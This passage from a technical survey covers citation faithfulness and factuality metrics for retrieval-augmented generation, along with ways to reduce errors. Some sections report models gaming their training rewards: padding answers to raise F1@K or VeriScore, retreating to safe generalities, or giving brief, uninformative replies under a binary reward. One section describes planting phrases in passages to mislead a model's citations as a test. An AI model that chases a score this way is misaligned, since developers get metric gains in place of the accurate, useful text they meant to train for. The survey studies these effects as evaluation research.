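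A correct citation lets a reader confirm a statement equally well whether or not it is faithful. Faithfulness matters when the documents change, because a model that has been writing from memory may keep giving the old answer after an operator replaces an outdated page.

Some systems write the text first and attach citations afterwards, which Wallat and colleagues consider unfaithful by design. Gao and colleagues tried this on ASQA. ChatGPT answered without any passages, and a program then cited the best match for each sentence from 100 retrieved passages. The answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as those written with passages in view (38.3% against 40.4%). But citation recall and precision were both 26.7%, compared with 73.6% and 72.5% when ChatGPT wrote and cited from the passages. The researchers read some of the answers and found many that were correct but resembled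 no retrieved passage, so the program had nothing suitable to cite.

To detect unfaithful citations in systems that cite as they write, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. They took a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", from a statement for which the model had cited a source, added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone states no fact, so adding it shouldn't make the model cite that passage. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

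*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

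Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cited the same passages without the planted words. This comparison matters most for passages the model had already cited for another sentence, because it cited all of those again with nothing planted. Counting citations anywhere in the answer would therefore not measure the effect of the words. For relevant passages the model had not cited, the planted words moved the citation in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

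Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. Their developers had used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers and did not penalize citing the wrong passage.

The difference between 57% and 14% partly reflects different models, prompts and ways of counting, so neither is a general rate. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that a model told to answer only from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites the altered passage, because that passage now contains the words. The experiments clearly show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but they are weaker evidence that the model had answered from memory.

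Self-RAG avoids part of this problem because it cites the passage it was given when it wrote the sentence. The content may still not have come from that passage. For instance, when Self-RAG stated Sergei Bodrov's birthplace, the passage it was using did not include it.

### How far to trust Self-RAG's grades

Self-RAG's generator learned its support grades from the critic, which had learned them from GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 90% of grades, and the critic agreed with GPT-4 on 93.5%. If these rates are exact, the critic would agree with the researchers between 83.5% and 96.5% of the time, depending on whether it differed from GPT-4 on good labels or bad ones. But the 90% comes from only 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

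The generator can add its own mistakes. The evidence on whether its grades are accurate comes from a small human evaluation, in which annotators mostly agreed with its relevance and support tokens.

A grader can also have a high agreement rate and still miss many of the failures that matter most. If 10 of 100 sentences are unsupported, a grader that approved everything would be right 90% of the time, and one that was right 93% of the time could still miss seven of the ten. The critic's 93.5% combines all three grades, so it doesn't show how many unsupported sentences the critic would catch.

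### How errors get past the check

Self-RAG's grades are sometimes wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, it retrieved a passage about *Lying*, a 2011 essay by Sam Harris, and named Harris as the author. It graded the passage "relevant", the answer "fully supported" and the response 5 out of 5 for usefulness. Human annotators judged the relevance and support grades incorrect because the passage is about a different book. The search caused this error, but the relevance grade is supposed to catch it.

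Wrong grades also occur when the passages are on the right subject. Asked when Sunday became the seventh day of the week, Self-RAG quoted a decree from 321 in which the Roman emperor Constantine ordered magistrates to rest and workshops to close. The cited passage, as Asai and colleagues print it, describes the decree but doesn't contain the quotation. Self-RAG then wrote that Constantine's adoption of Sunday as a day of rest "made Sunday the seventh day of the week". The printed part of the passage cited for this sentence mentions the adoption but not its supposed result. Self-RAG graded both sentences "fully supported". Asai and colleagues comment only on the day of rest in this output, which the passages do support.

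Self-RAG may also keep a sentence that it has correctly graded as poorly supported, because support is only one part of a draft's score. It kept its sentences about Rory Tapner and G. Venugopal's songs despite their poor grades. The grade could still warn readers if the program displayed it next to the sentence instead of removing the reflection tokens that record it.

When Asai and colleagues gave support more weight in Self-RAG, its citations became more precise but its MAUVE score fell. MAUVE measures fluency by comparing a set of generated texts with human writing. Gao and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to length and style, and they use it mainly to confirm that text is readable. Part of the drop may therefore come from shorter answers rather than worse writing.

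Choosing text by a grader's score also makes that score overstate the text's quality. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each ASQA question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On the answers that people also judged, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but raised recall as judged by people by only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%. The selection favours well-cited answers, but also badly cited ones that the grader scores too highly. Self-RAG could have the same problem, since it chooses among drafts partly by its own grades.

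Finally, some sentences, such as the two additions to Bodrov's biography, get no support grade. Tests of the tokens' accuracy leave these sentences out because they have no token to check.

Self-RAG's citation scores may understate this problem for biographies. On ASQA, the system retrieved a passage for every sentence, but the released biography program can write some sentences without retrieving a new one, so more of the text goes unchecked.

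## Measuring coverage, importance and the reliability of the judge

FActScore measures only precision, so it does little to reward full coverage of a subject. A one-sentence biography can be fully supported but say too little to be useful. Newer scores also reward coverage, skip statements that can't be checked, or focus on the most important claims. All of these scores depend on a judge, and tests published in 2026 show that both judge models and human experts often misjudge individual claims.

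### Rewarding coverage

Researchers at Google DeepMind released SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It splits an answer into claims, the term later papers usually use for atomic facts, and rewrites each one so that it names its subject. It then drops claims irrelevant to the request and checks the rest with Google searches. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps SAFE's scoring formula but extracts claims differently.

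For an answer with $N$ claims, $S$ of them supported, precision $P$ and recall $R$ are

$$P=\frac{S}{N}\qquad R=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the number of supported facts a user wants, since nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer should contain. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

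$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose $K$ is 40. A biography with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. A biography with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90 and full recall, so it scores about 0.95. Changing $K$ changes the gap between the two scores and can even reverse their order.

| $K$ | Ten claims, all supported | 50 claims, 45 supported |
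|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 26 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Song, Kim and Iyyer set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers they collected for each kind of request, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chat requests. *FactAlign* (2024) used 100 and told models to give as many details as possible. The median depends on which models are compared, so adding several wordy models would raise $K$ and could lower the other models' scores.

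The right $K$ also depends on how finely a program splits the text into claims. Testing claim splitters on the same texts, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* counted an average of 22.9 claims with FActScore's method and 8.3 with VeriScore's, so a $K$ chosen for one is wrong for the other.

F1@K can also reward guessing. As long as an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, its score is $2S/(N+K)$. Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The ten-claim biography above scores 0.40, so adding a claim with a better than 20% chance of being supported raises its expected score. If the system adds 20 claims and half of them are supported, its precision falls from 100% to 67%, but its score rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Tuning a system to this score would therefore encourage padding in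 biographies of obscure people.

Recall in this sense counts supported claims regardless of their content. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls it "helpfulness", but a biography with 40 supported claims about an actor's minor films would get the maximum score even if it left out the role that made the actor famous. Ju and colleagues' sub-questions avoid this problem because they specify which facts a text should include.

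### Claims that nobody can check

FActScore's method splits everything in a text into facts, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. This does little harm in a biography, but an explanation of plant pigments may compare one to a superhero's cape, which no source will support.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state, with any details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and opinions. In answers by GPT-4, it found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, one in ordinary chat and almost none in short stories.

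Annotators compared the claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE from 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. SAFE had split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because the researchers left out its relevance check to save time and money.

VeriScore's filter has a drawback for biographies. PerplexityAI copied praise of Chadwick Boseman, which Min and colleagues counted as an error, but VeriScore would probably skip it as opinion.

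Search results often leave a claim unsettled. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, only 3% contradicted and 42% unsettled. In a separate analysis, the researchers examined GPT-4o's claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore had marked the claim as unsupported, but the researchers searched extensively and found no evidence for or against it.

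Scores on biographies are also poor predictors of scores on other tasks. Among the 16 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat GPT-4o by 54.8 to 51.5 on ordinary chat requests but lost by 30.0 to 56.7 on biographies.

### Trivial claims and vital ones

A system can raise its precision by stating the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to repeat something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami, and it wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a squad and plays in a league. Models trained to write this way can get more than 80% of their claims marked as supported while giving almost no information.

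CORE is a filter that removes such claims before the judge sees them. It starts with a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". Each claim $c_i$ gets a weight based on how surprising it is to someone who knows only those statements:

$$w_i=-\log P(c_i\mid H)$$

A near-certain claim has a weight close to zero. The program then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight, but it cannot select two claims if one entails the other. It also requires most of the selected claims to follow from the original text, in case the splitter introduced errors.

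Suppose a biography yields four claims: Marta Velling is a person, she directed a herbarium, she directed the Tarn Herbarium from 1988 to 2003, and she won the Harrow Medal. The passage supports the first three, so precision is 75%. CORE would drop the first as trivial and the second because the third entails it. The passage supports one of the two remaining claims, so precision falls to 50%.

A surprising claim can still be unimportant. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important to the request, regardless of whether it was true. Vital precision is the share of vital claims that are supported. For vital recall, a model uses source documents to list the facts a good answer needs, and the score is the share of the vital facts that the answer contains.

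To test these measures, the researchers collected answers to 6,733 requests and had a model remove or falsify the most important fact in each answer. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the model changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the opening sentence and left the rest of the answer the same.

| Type of request | Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
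| One correct answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| One correct answer | Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| One correct answer | Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Vital precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Open-ended | Vital recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |

For questions with one correct answer, replacing that answer with a false one lowered FActScore by only six points but lowered vital precision by 24. No precision score detected a missing answer, since leaving out a fact doesn't make the other claims false.

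The advantage almost disappeared for open-ended requests, which include biographies. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital, so one falsified fact was again a small part of the total. Wanner and colleagues note that a person's birthplace, occupation and achievements have no agreed order of importance. A stricter version of their measure, which flags any answer with an unsupported vital claim, flagged 74% of the falsified open-ended answers but also 53% of the originals.

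### Claims cut out of context

Splitting a text can leave claims that make no sense alone. A checker given "She left in 2003" cannot tell who left or what she left. Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone is called decontextualisation. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, require the rewritten claim to be understandable by itself and to add as little information as possible.

"Marta Velling left the Tarn Herbarium in 2003" meets both requirements. "Marta Velling, winner of the Harrow Medal, left the Tarn Herbarium in 2003" adds too much, because the claim would fail over the invented medal even though the date is correct. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" adds too little and will wrongly pass unless the rewritten claim identifies him as a swimmer.

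VeriScore's extractor reads up to three sentences before each sentence and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with names. *ElementCheck* (August 2026) avoids much of the problem by keeping whole sentences. A model first replaces the pronouns, then lists the people, places, dates and other things in a sentence and links the pairs that the sentence connects. If all the items are connected and no two are more than three links apart, a judge checks the whole sentence at once.

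For more complex sentences, the judge assesses each linked pair using the full sentence as context. One refuted pair is enough to reject the sentence. If some pairs remain uncertain, the program rewrites that part of the sentence as a new claim, searches again and checks the claim.

ElementCheck was about as good as VeriScore at separating supported sentences from the rest (73.8% against 74.4%), using GPT-4o mini on 2,468 sentences that three methods had all judged. These figures average the accuracy on each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. ElementCheck did better than VeriScore when the methods also had to separate refuted sentences from those with too little evidence (57.1% against 51.8%).

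ElementCheck finds many more errors with a second search. With the rule for selecting complex sentences switched off, a single search caught 16% of the unsupported sentences, and adding a second search for uncertain parts raised this to 52%. Turning the rule back on cut the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21%, with no loss of accuracy.

Judging whole sentences also brings back the problem that led Min and colleagues to use atomic facts. ElementCheck rejects a sentence with one wrong date even if the sentence also contains four correct facts. The method is therefore better for identifying which sentences to distrust than for measuring how much of a text is correct.

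### Judging the answer whole or in pieces

Splitting an answer into claims does not always help the judge. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judge models a question, a reference answer and an answer to label as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Different prompts told the judge to split the answer into claims, split the reference, split both, or judge the answer as a whole.

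One test of the judges used ASQA's ambiguous questions. Half the answers were exact copies of the reference. The rest covered only half of the expected information, so their correct label was "partially supported". The table shows how often each judge gave the correct label.

| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
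| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

When GPT-4.1 split the answer into claims, it recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers. It could confirm every claim it found, but the procedure had no step for listing what was missing. Splitting the reference did list what was missing, and used about 28% more tokens than judging the answer whole. On a different set of questions, where the wrong answers stated common misconceptions, every method scored at least 93%, and splitting the answer did slightly better than judging it whole.

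The ranking depends on whether a correct but incomplete answer counts as "supported". Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ones because everything in them was correct. With these labels, splitting the answer did better than judging it whole by one or two cases for each model, and splitting the reference came last. The sample is small, but the reversal makes sense, since a judge that detects omissions well will reject answers that a more lenient person accepts.

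This suggests two checks for a biography written from retrieved passages. The first splits the biography into facts and tests whether the passages support each one. The second splits the passages into facts to find any the biography left out. Because the passages contain much that a good biography should omit, the second check also needs a way to choose the important facts.

### How often judges accept unsupported claims

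*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers by the share of unsupported claims they wrongly accepted. The table gives results on 6,954 claims labelled by people. Macro-F1 combines a checker's performance on supported and unsupported claims, with a maximum of 100. The number of searches is an average over this set and a second set with labels from VeriScore.

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 | Searches per answer |
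|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89.7% | 54.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 61.5% | 70.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42.1% | 72.2 | 0 |
| SAFE | 65.6% | 62.1 | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 60.9 | 19.2 |
| FActScore | 47.4% | 64.6 | 35.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 65.0 | 15.6 |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 74.1 | 3.1 |

*VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore that extracts and checks all the claims together with one trained model. EAVer also uses one model for the whole answer. It groups claims about the same subject and judges a group directly if it is confident about every claim in it. Otherwise it runs a search for the group and keeps a short note of the evidence that it can reuse for related claims. It learned this procedure from 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8.

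Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Its confidence also did not always indicate when it needed help. On the second set, it correctly judged 85% of the claims on which it had high confidence, 80% of those on which it had the lowest confidence, and only 67% of those in between. The researchers suggest that claims in the middle group often seem familiar and lead to vague searches. For example, a search about Einstein winning the Nobel Prize in 1922 returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

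The comparison is weakened because each checker split the answers into claims in its own way, and the researchers scored only the claims whose wording roughly matched a human-labelled one. FActScore's claims matched poorly, so its figures cover a different selection of claims from EAVer's.

A judge's mistakes also shrink the differences between systems. Let $p$ be the true share of supported claims, $f$ the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, and $r$ the share of supported claims that it rejects. The measured score is

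$$m=p(1-r)+(1-p)f$$

If $f$ and $r$ are the same for two systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-r-f$. With EAVer's $f$ of about 0.36 and an assumed $r$ of 0.05, systems with true scores of 90% and 80% would appear to score 89% and 83%. The better system still scores higher, but its lead falls from ten points to six. If the judge is more lenient towards one system's style of writing, their ranking can also change.

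### Research reports and unreliable labels

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy by comparing it with human labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate those labels are for research reports written by AI agents that read many sources. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in the specialists' own fields. Among these claims they hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error.

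The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they recognized as sound. Checking such a claim can take hours, because the evidence may be spread over several papers.

The researchers then showed the specialists the verdicts and evidence of three AI checkers, one after another, and let them revise their labels. Accuracy rose to 90.9%, though some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again. The specialists still used their own judgment. With the first checker, they kept a correct label despite a wrong AI verdict in 13.3% of cases and switched to a wrong one in 2.8%.

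The researchers used the revised labels to compare automatic checkers on 621 claims, running each checker with GPT-4.1. SAFE was right 55.9% of the time and VeriScore 52.5%. Both read only the short snippets that a search engine displays. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, was right 83.4% of the time. It reads whole documents, asks follow-up questions about them and searches again if necessary.

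That lead is probably somewhat too large. The specialists had reviewed evidence from three AI checkers, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so its arguments helped to shape the labels used to score it. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

SAFE erred in opposite directions in the two studies. In the EAVer comparison, it labeled about two-thirds of the unsupported claims as supported. On research reports, it correctly labeled only 41% of the supported claims, apparently because snippets rarely contain the evidence for a technical claim. A correction based on one kind of text could therefore make the scores for another kind less accurate.

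Huang and colleagues also found faulty labels in older test sets. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. The researchers reviewed the disagreements, found that many of the labels were wrong or ambiguous, and estimated DeepFact-Eval's accuracy at 94.7%. Reviewing only disagreements can raise a checker's score but not lower it, because it misses claims that both the checker and the label got wrong.

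### Supplied passages or the open web

FACTS Grounding checks an answer against the supplied document alone, while SAFE and VeriScore search the web. Running both checks on a biography helps locate the cause of an error. If the passages don't support a claim but the web does, the generator has probably added something true, such as Velling's memoir. If the passages support a claim that the web contradicts, such as the wrong year for her departure, the error comes from the source. A claim that fails both checks may be invented or altered, or the search may have missed the evidence.

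The choice between the two checks can also change which texts score best. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On one dataset, of scientific papers rewritten as news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when they were checked only against the source. Their scores recovered when the check included outside knowledge. The human writers had more often added correct background to explain technical terms. Across all five datasets, FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and a fourth checker all rated the human summaries more accurate than the models', but they did not all rank the same model first.

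| What the tester wants to know | Suitable measure | What to check against |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system keep to its documents? | Share of the answer's claims that are supported | The supplied passages |
| Does it use the important parts of them? | Share of the important facts that the answer contains | A list of facts drawn from the passages |
| Which system gives accurate and detailed answers on general topics? | F1@K, published with precision and $K$ | The open web |
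| Does it get the main point of a question right? | Precision and recall for vital claims | A trusted source |
| Does it keep people with the same name apart? | D-FActScore | Each person's own page |
| Are the claims in a research report sound? | A checker that reads whole documents, with experts reviewing disputed claims | The wider literature |

For private documents, the only practical choice is to check claims against the supplied passages, because the web seldom contains the same facts. For research reports, Huang and colleagues point out that checking each claim against its citation misses claims without citations and accepts claims whose cited source is outdated or disputed.

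## Methods that reduce the remaining errors, and their costs

Developers can reduce these errors while training a model, while it generates each word, or after it has finished a text. Most methods target claims the model adds from its parametric memory or facts it changes when restating the documents. Nearly all of them have drawbacks, usually less detail or more computing time.

### Training on deliberately unfaithful answers

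Language models contain many attention heads, small components that set how much each earlier token influences the next one. Some, known as retrieval heads, do most of the copying from supplied text. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), Huang, Feng and colleagues switched off these heads in Llama 2-chat models and measured how much of each long answer the supplied documents supported. With 100 retrieval heads off, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.1% to 35.6%. Switching off other heads at random made no significant difference.

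The errors also looked natural. Fabrications made up 36% of the errors with the heads off and 40% of the errors the models made unaided. The researchers' method, RHIO, uses this to produce bad examples cheaply:

1. A model with its top 100 retrieval heads switched off writes unfaithful answers.
2. Training shows the model faithful and unfaithful answers, with a different marker in front of each kind.
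3. When the trained model writes, the system scores the next token twice, once under each marker, and favours tokens that score better under the faithful one.

The last step is a form of contrastive decoding. If $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are a token's scores under the faithful and unfaithful markers, the system uses

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z^{+} - \alpha\,z^{-}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.2. The test used five sets of questions with documents chosen to contain the answers, so failed retrieval explains little of the remaining error. The last column shows how many of the expected claims appeared in answers to questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum.

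| System | Supported statements (%) | Expected claims included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.0 | 47.9 |
| RHIO 7B, training only | 80.0 | 43.1 |
| RHIO 7B, training and decoding | 82.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, ordinary fine-tuning | 74.4 | 47.7 |
| RHIO 13B, training only | 80.4 | 48.1 |
| RHIO 13B, training and decoding | 83.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.3 | 59.0 |

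RHIO removed about a third of the smaller model's unsupported statements, but its answers to the forum questions left out more of the required content. In the larger model, the decoding step caused all of this loss. But people who rated some of the answers found the larger RHIO model more complete than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring it 3.8 out of 5 against 3.2, with GPT-4o at 4.2. The loss may therefore be specific to the forum questions.

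The realism of the bad examples seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues made them by swapping names in good answers instead, the smaller model reached 73.4%, barely more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Two rewards that favour different behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model learns to do whatever raises its score, which may not be what the developers wanted.

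Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reward coverage. Their method, RioRAG, retrieves web pages for a question, extracts short facts from each page and merges them into a checklist $C$. An answer $o$ of length $l$ earns

$$r = \frac{\text{number of facts in } C \text{ that } o \text{ contains}}{|C|} \times D(l)$$

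Here $D(l)$ is 1 for answers up to a set length $l_0$. For longer answers it decreases as $\exp\left[-k\left(\frac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^m\right]$, where $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ control how fast it falls.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reward the absence of contradictions. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward compares the whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ with retrieved documents $C(x,y)$:

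$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the judge model finds no contradiction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the checklist for Marta Velling has five facts: her year of birth, her post, the year she started, the year she left, and her eleven species of moss. All the invented biographies below are within the length limit, and no document mentions a medal.

| Biography | Coverage reward | Binary reward |
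|---|---|---|
| All five facts | 1.0 | 1 |
| All five facts and an invented medal | 1.0 | 1 |
| Four facts, with the year she left changed to 2013 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Velling is a botanist." | 0 | 1 |

The coverage reward increases with the amount of retrieved material included, up to the length limit. It penalizes an invented statement only if the statement makes the text too long, and it penalizes an altered fact no more than a missing one. The binary reward penalizes the altered date heavily but, like the coverage reward, does not penalize the medal. It also gives full marks to a biography that contains almost nothing.

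The binary reward also favours short texts, because every extra claim adds another chance of a contradiction. Only a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour counteracts this. When Chen and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model learned to give brief, uninformative replies.

Training with a suitable penalty reduced the average number of claims in biographies by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). The average share of unsupported claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The model wrote all of these biographies from memory, since the method uses retrieval only to check answers during training. The experiments therefore don't show how much a model with the right passages in its prompt would gain.

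Chen and colleagues also trained the model using VeriScore, which gives partial credit for each supported claim, as the reward. This lowered the share of unsupported claims to 51.7%, but the model's score on a general chat test fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, it fell only to 53.9. The researchers found that a model could raise its VeriScore by adding accurate but irrelevant statements or by keeping to safe generalities.

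RioRAG was trained and tested with retrieved pages. On a collection of ten question sets, it included 66.3% of the expected facts, compared with 38.3% for ordinary RAG and 62.6% for the best alternative training method. Its hallucination score was 20.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary RAG. This drop is surprising because the reward does not penalize invented claims, but perhaps answers filled with checklist facts have less room for them.

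Without the length limit, answers grew much longer while the reward barely rose, and the share of expected facts on another test fell from 72.8% to 56.2%. Building the checklist also takes time. Calculating the reward took 2.3 seconds per example, about twice as long as asking a judge model for one overall score, but running the steps in parallel reduced this to less than one second.

### Adjusting each word as the model writes

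Contrastive decoding can also work without any training. The system calculates the next token's scores twice, once with the retrieved passage in the prompt ($z_t^{\text{ctx}}$) and once without it ($z_t^{\text{mem}}$). Subtracting part of the second set weakens the influence of parametric memory:

$$z_t = (1+\alpha_t)\,z_t^{\text{ctx}} - \alpha_t\,z_t^{\text{mem}}$$

An earlier method, context-aware decoding (CAD), uses the same $\alpha$ for every token. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIDES* that this is wasteful because passage and memory conflict at only a few tokens, such as names and dates. FIDES sets $\alpha_t$ at each step from three signals: how far the two predictions differ, how far the model's internal states differ, and how much its prediction changes between the middle and last layers. In one test, $\alpha_t$ averaged 0.84 on answer tokens and 0.25 on words such as "the"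 and "of".

Suppose the model has written "Velling directed the herbarium until" and is choosing between 2003, the year given in the passage, and 2004, the year it learned in training. The scores in this example are invented, and $\alpha_t$ is 0.8.

| Next token | Score with the passage | Score without it | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.20 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.96 |

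Ordinary decoding would choose 2004, but 2003 has the higher combined score. In this example the passage is wrong and Velling stayed until 2004, so FIDES would replace the correct date with a wrong one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can follow incorrect evidence.

The main tests use short answers and passages with deliberately altered answers. On questions with swapped names and numbers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the passage's answer 70.2% of the time with ordinary decoding, 81.6% with CAD and 88.2% with FIDES. The full test also included questions without the altered passage. Across all questions, CAD lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 30.3%, while FIDES raised it to 43.4%. Both methods need a second calculation for every token, which roughly doubles the computation, and FIDES adds 8% to 11% on top of CAD.

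FIDES can help a model follow a passage that conflicts with its memory, but the formula suggests that it does little when the passage omits a fact. If a passage doesn't mention Velling's birthplace and has no effect on the model's guess, the two scores are equal and the formula returns the ordinary score. Nobody has shown that the gains from FIDES carry over to long text such as biographies, where many additions arise when the passage omits the relevant fact.

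### Correcting the finished text

*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025), short for Retrieval Augmented Correction, edits the generator's output without changing the generator. It splits the text into atomic facts and compares each with the passages the system has already retrieved. A model labels each fact "true", "false" or "not mentioned", rewrites the false ones, and revises the text to match. In a draft biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan, for example, RAC changed the start of his career from television dramas and films to musical theatre.

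RAC keeps all facts labelled "not mentioned", because removing them gave worse results in early trials. It therefore targets altered facts and leaves most additions in the text.

The gains from RAC are small when the generator already has good documents. Biographies that five models wrote with documents had FActScores between 90.2 and 93.4. RAC raised these scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points, and most of the increases are within the margin of error. RAC helps models writing from memory much more, mainly because it gives them access to documents. It raised the score of Llama 2-chat with 7 billion parameters from 48.7 to 79.8, but the same model scored 90.2 without RAC when it received the documents before writing.

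Writing a biography with RAC takes 3.9 times as long as writing one without correction and uses three times as many tokens. EVER, an older method that searches again for each sentence, raised GPT-4o's score by 3.8 points, while RAC raised it by 0.2. But EVER took 98 times as long as writing without correction. Correction can also lower the score, as it did when RARR, another older method, reduced GPT-3.5's from 93.4 to 85.5.

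In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared ways of handling unsupported claims, including those the source does not mention. They took 916 answers from the RAGTruth collection that a detector had flagged as faulty and split them into 7,926 claims. A second model marked 3,014 of the claims as unsupported. The system then deleted each of these, replaced it with text from the source, or had a model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system tried a simpler repair, and deleted the claim if that failed too.

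One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting kept "She could face 15 years in prison". Replacement sometimes introduced serious errors, such as swapping a claim about a restaurant's classy atmosphere for a complaint about its menu.

Three judge models then checked whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported. The table shows by how many percentage points each repair reduced the share of answers judged faulty.

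| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replacing | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

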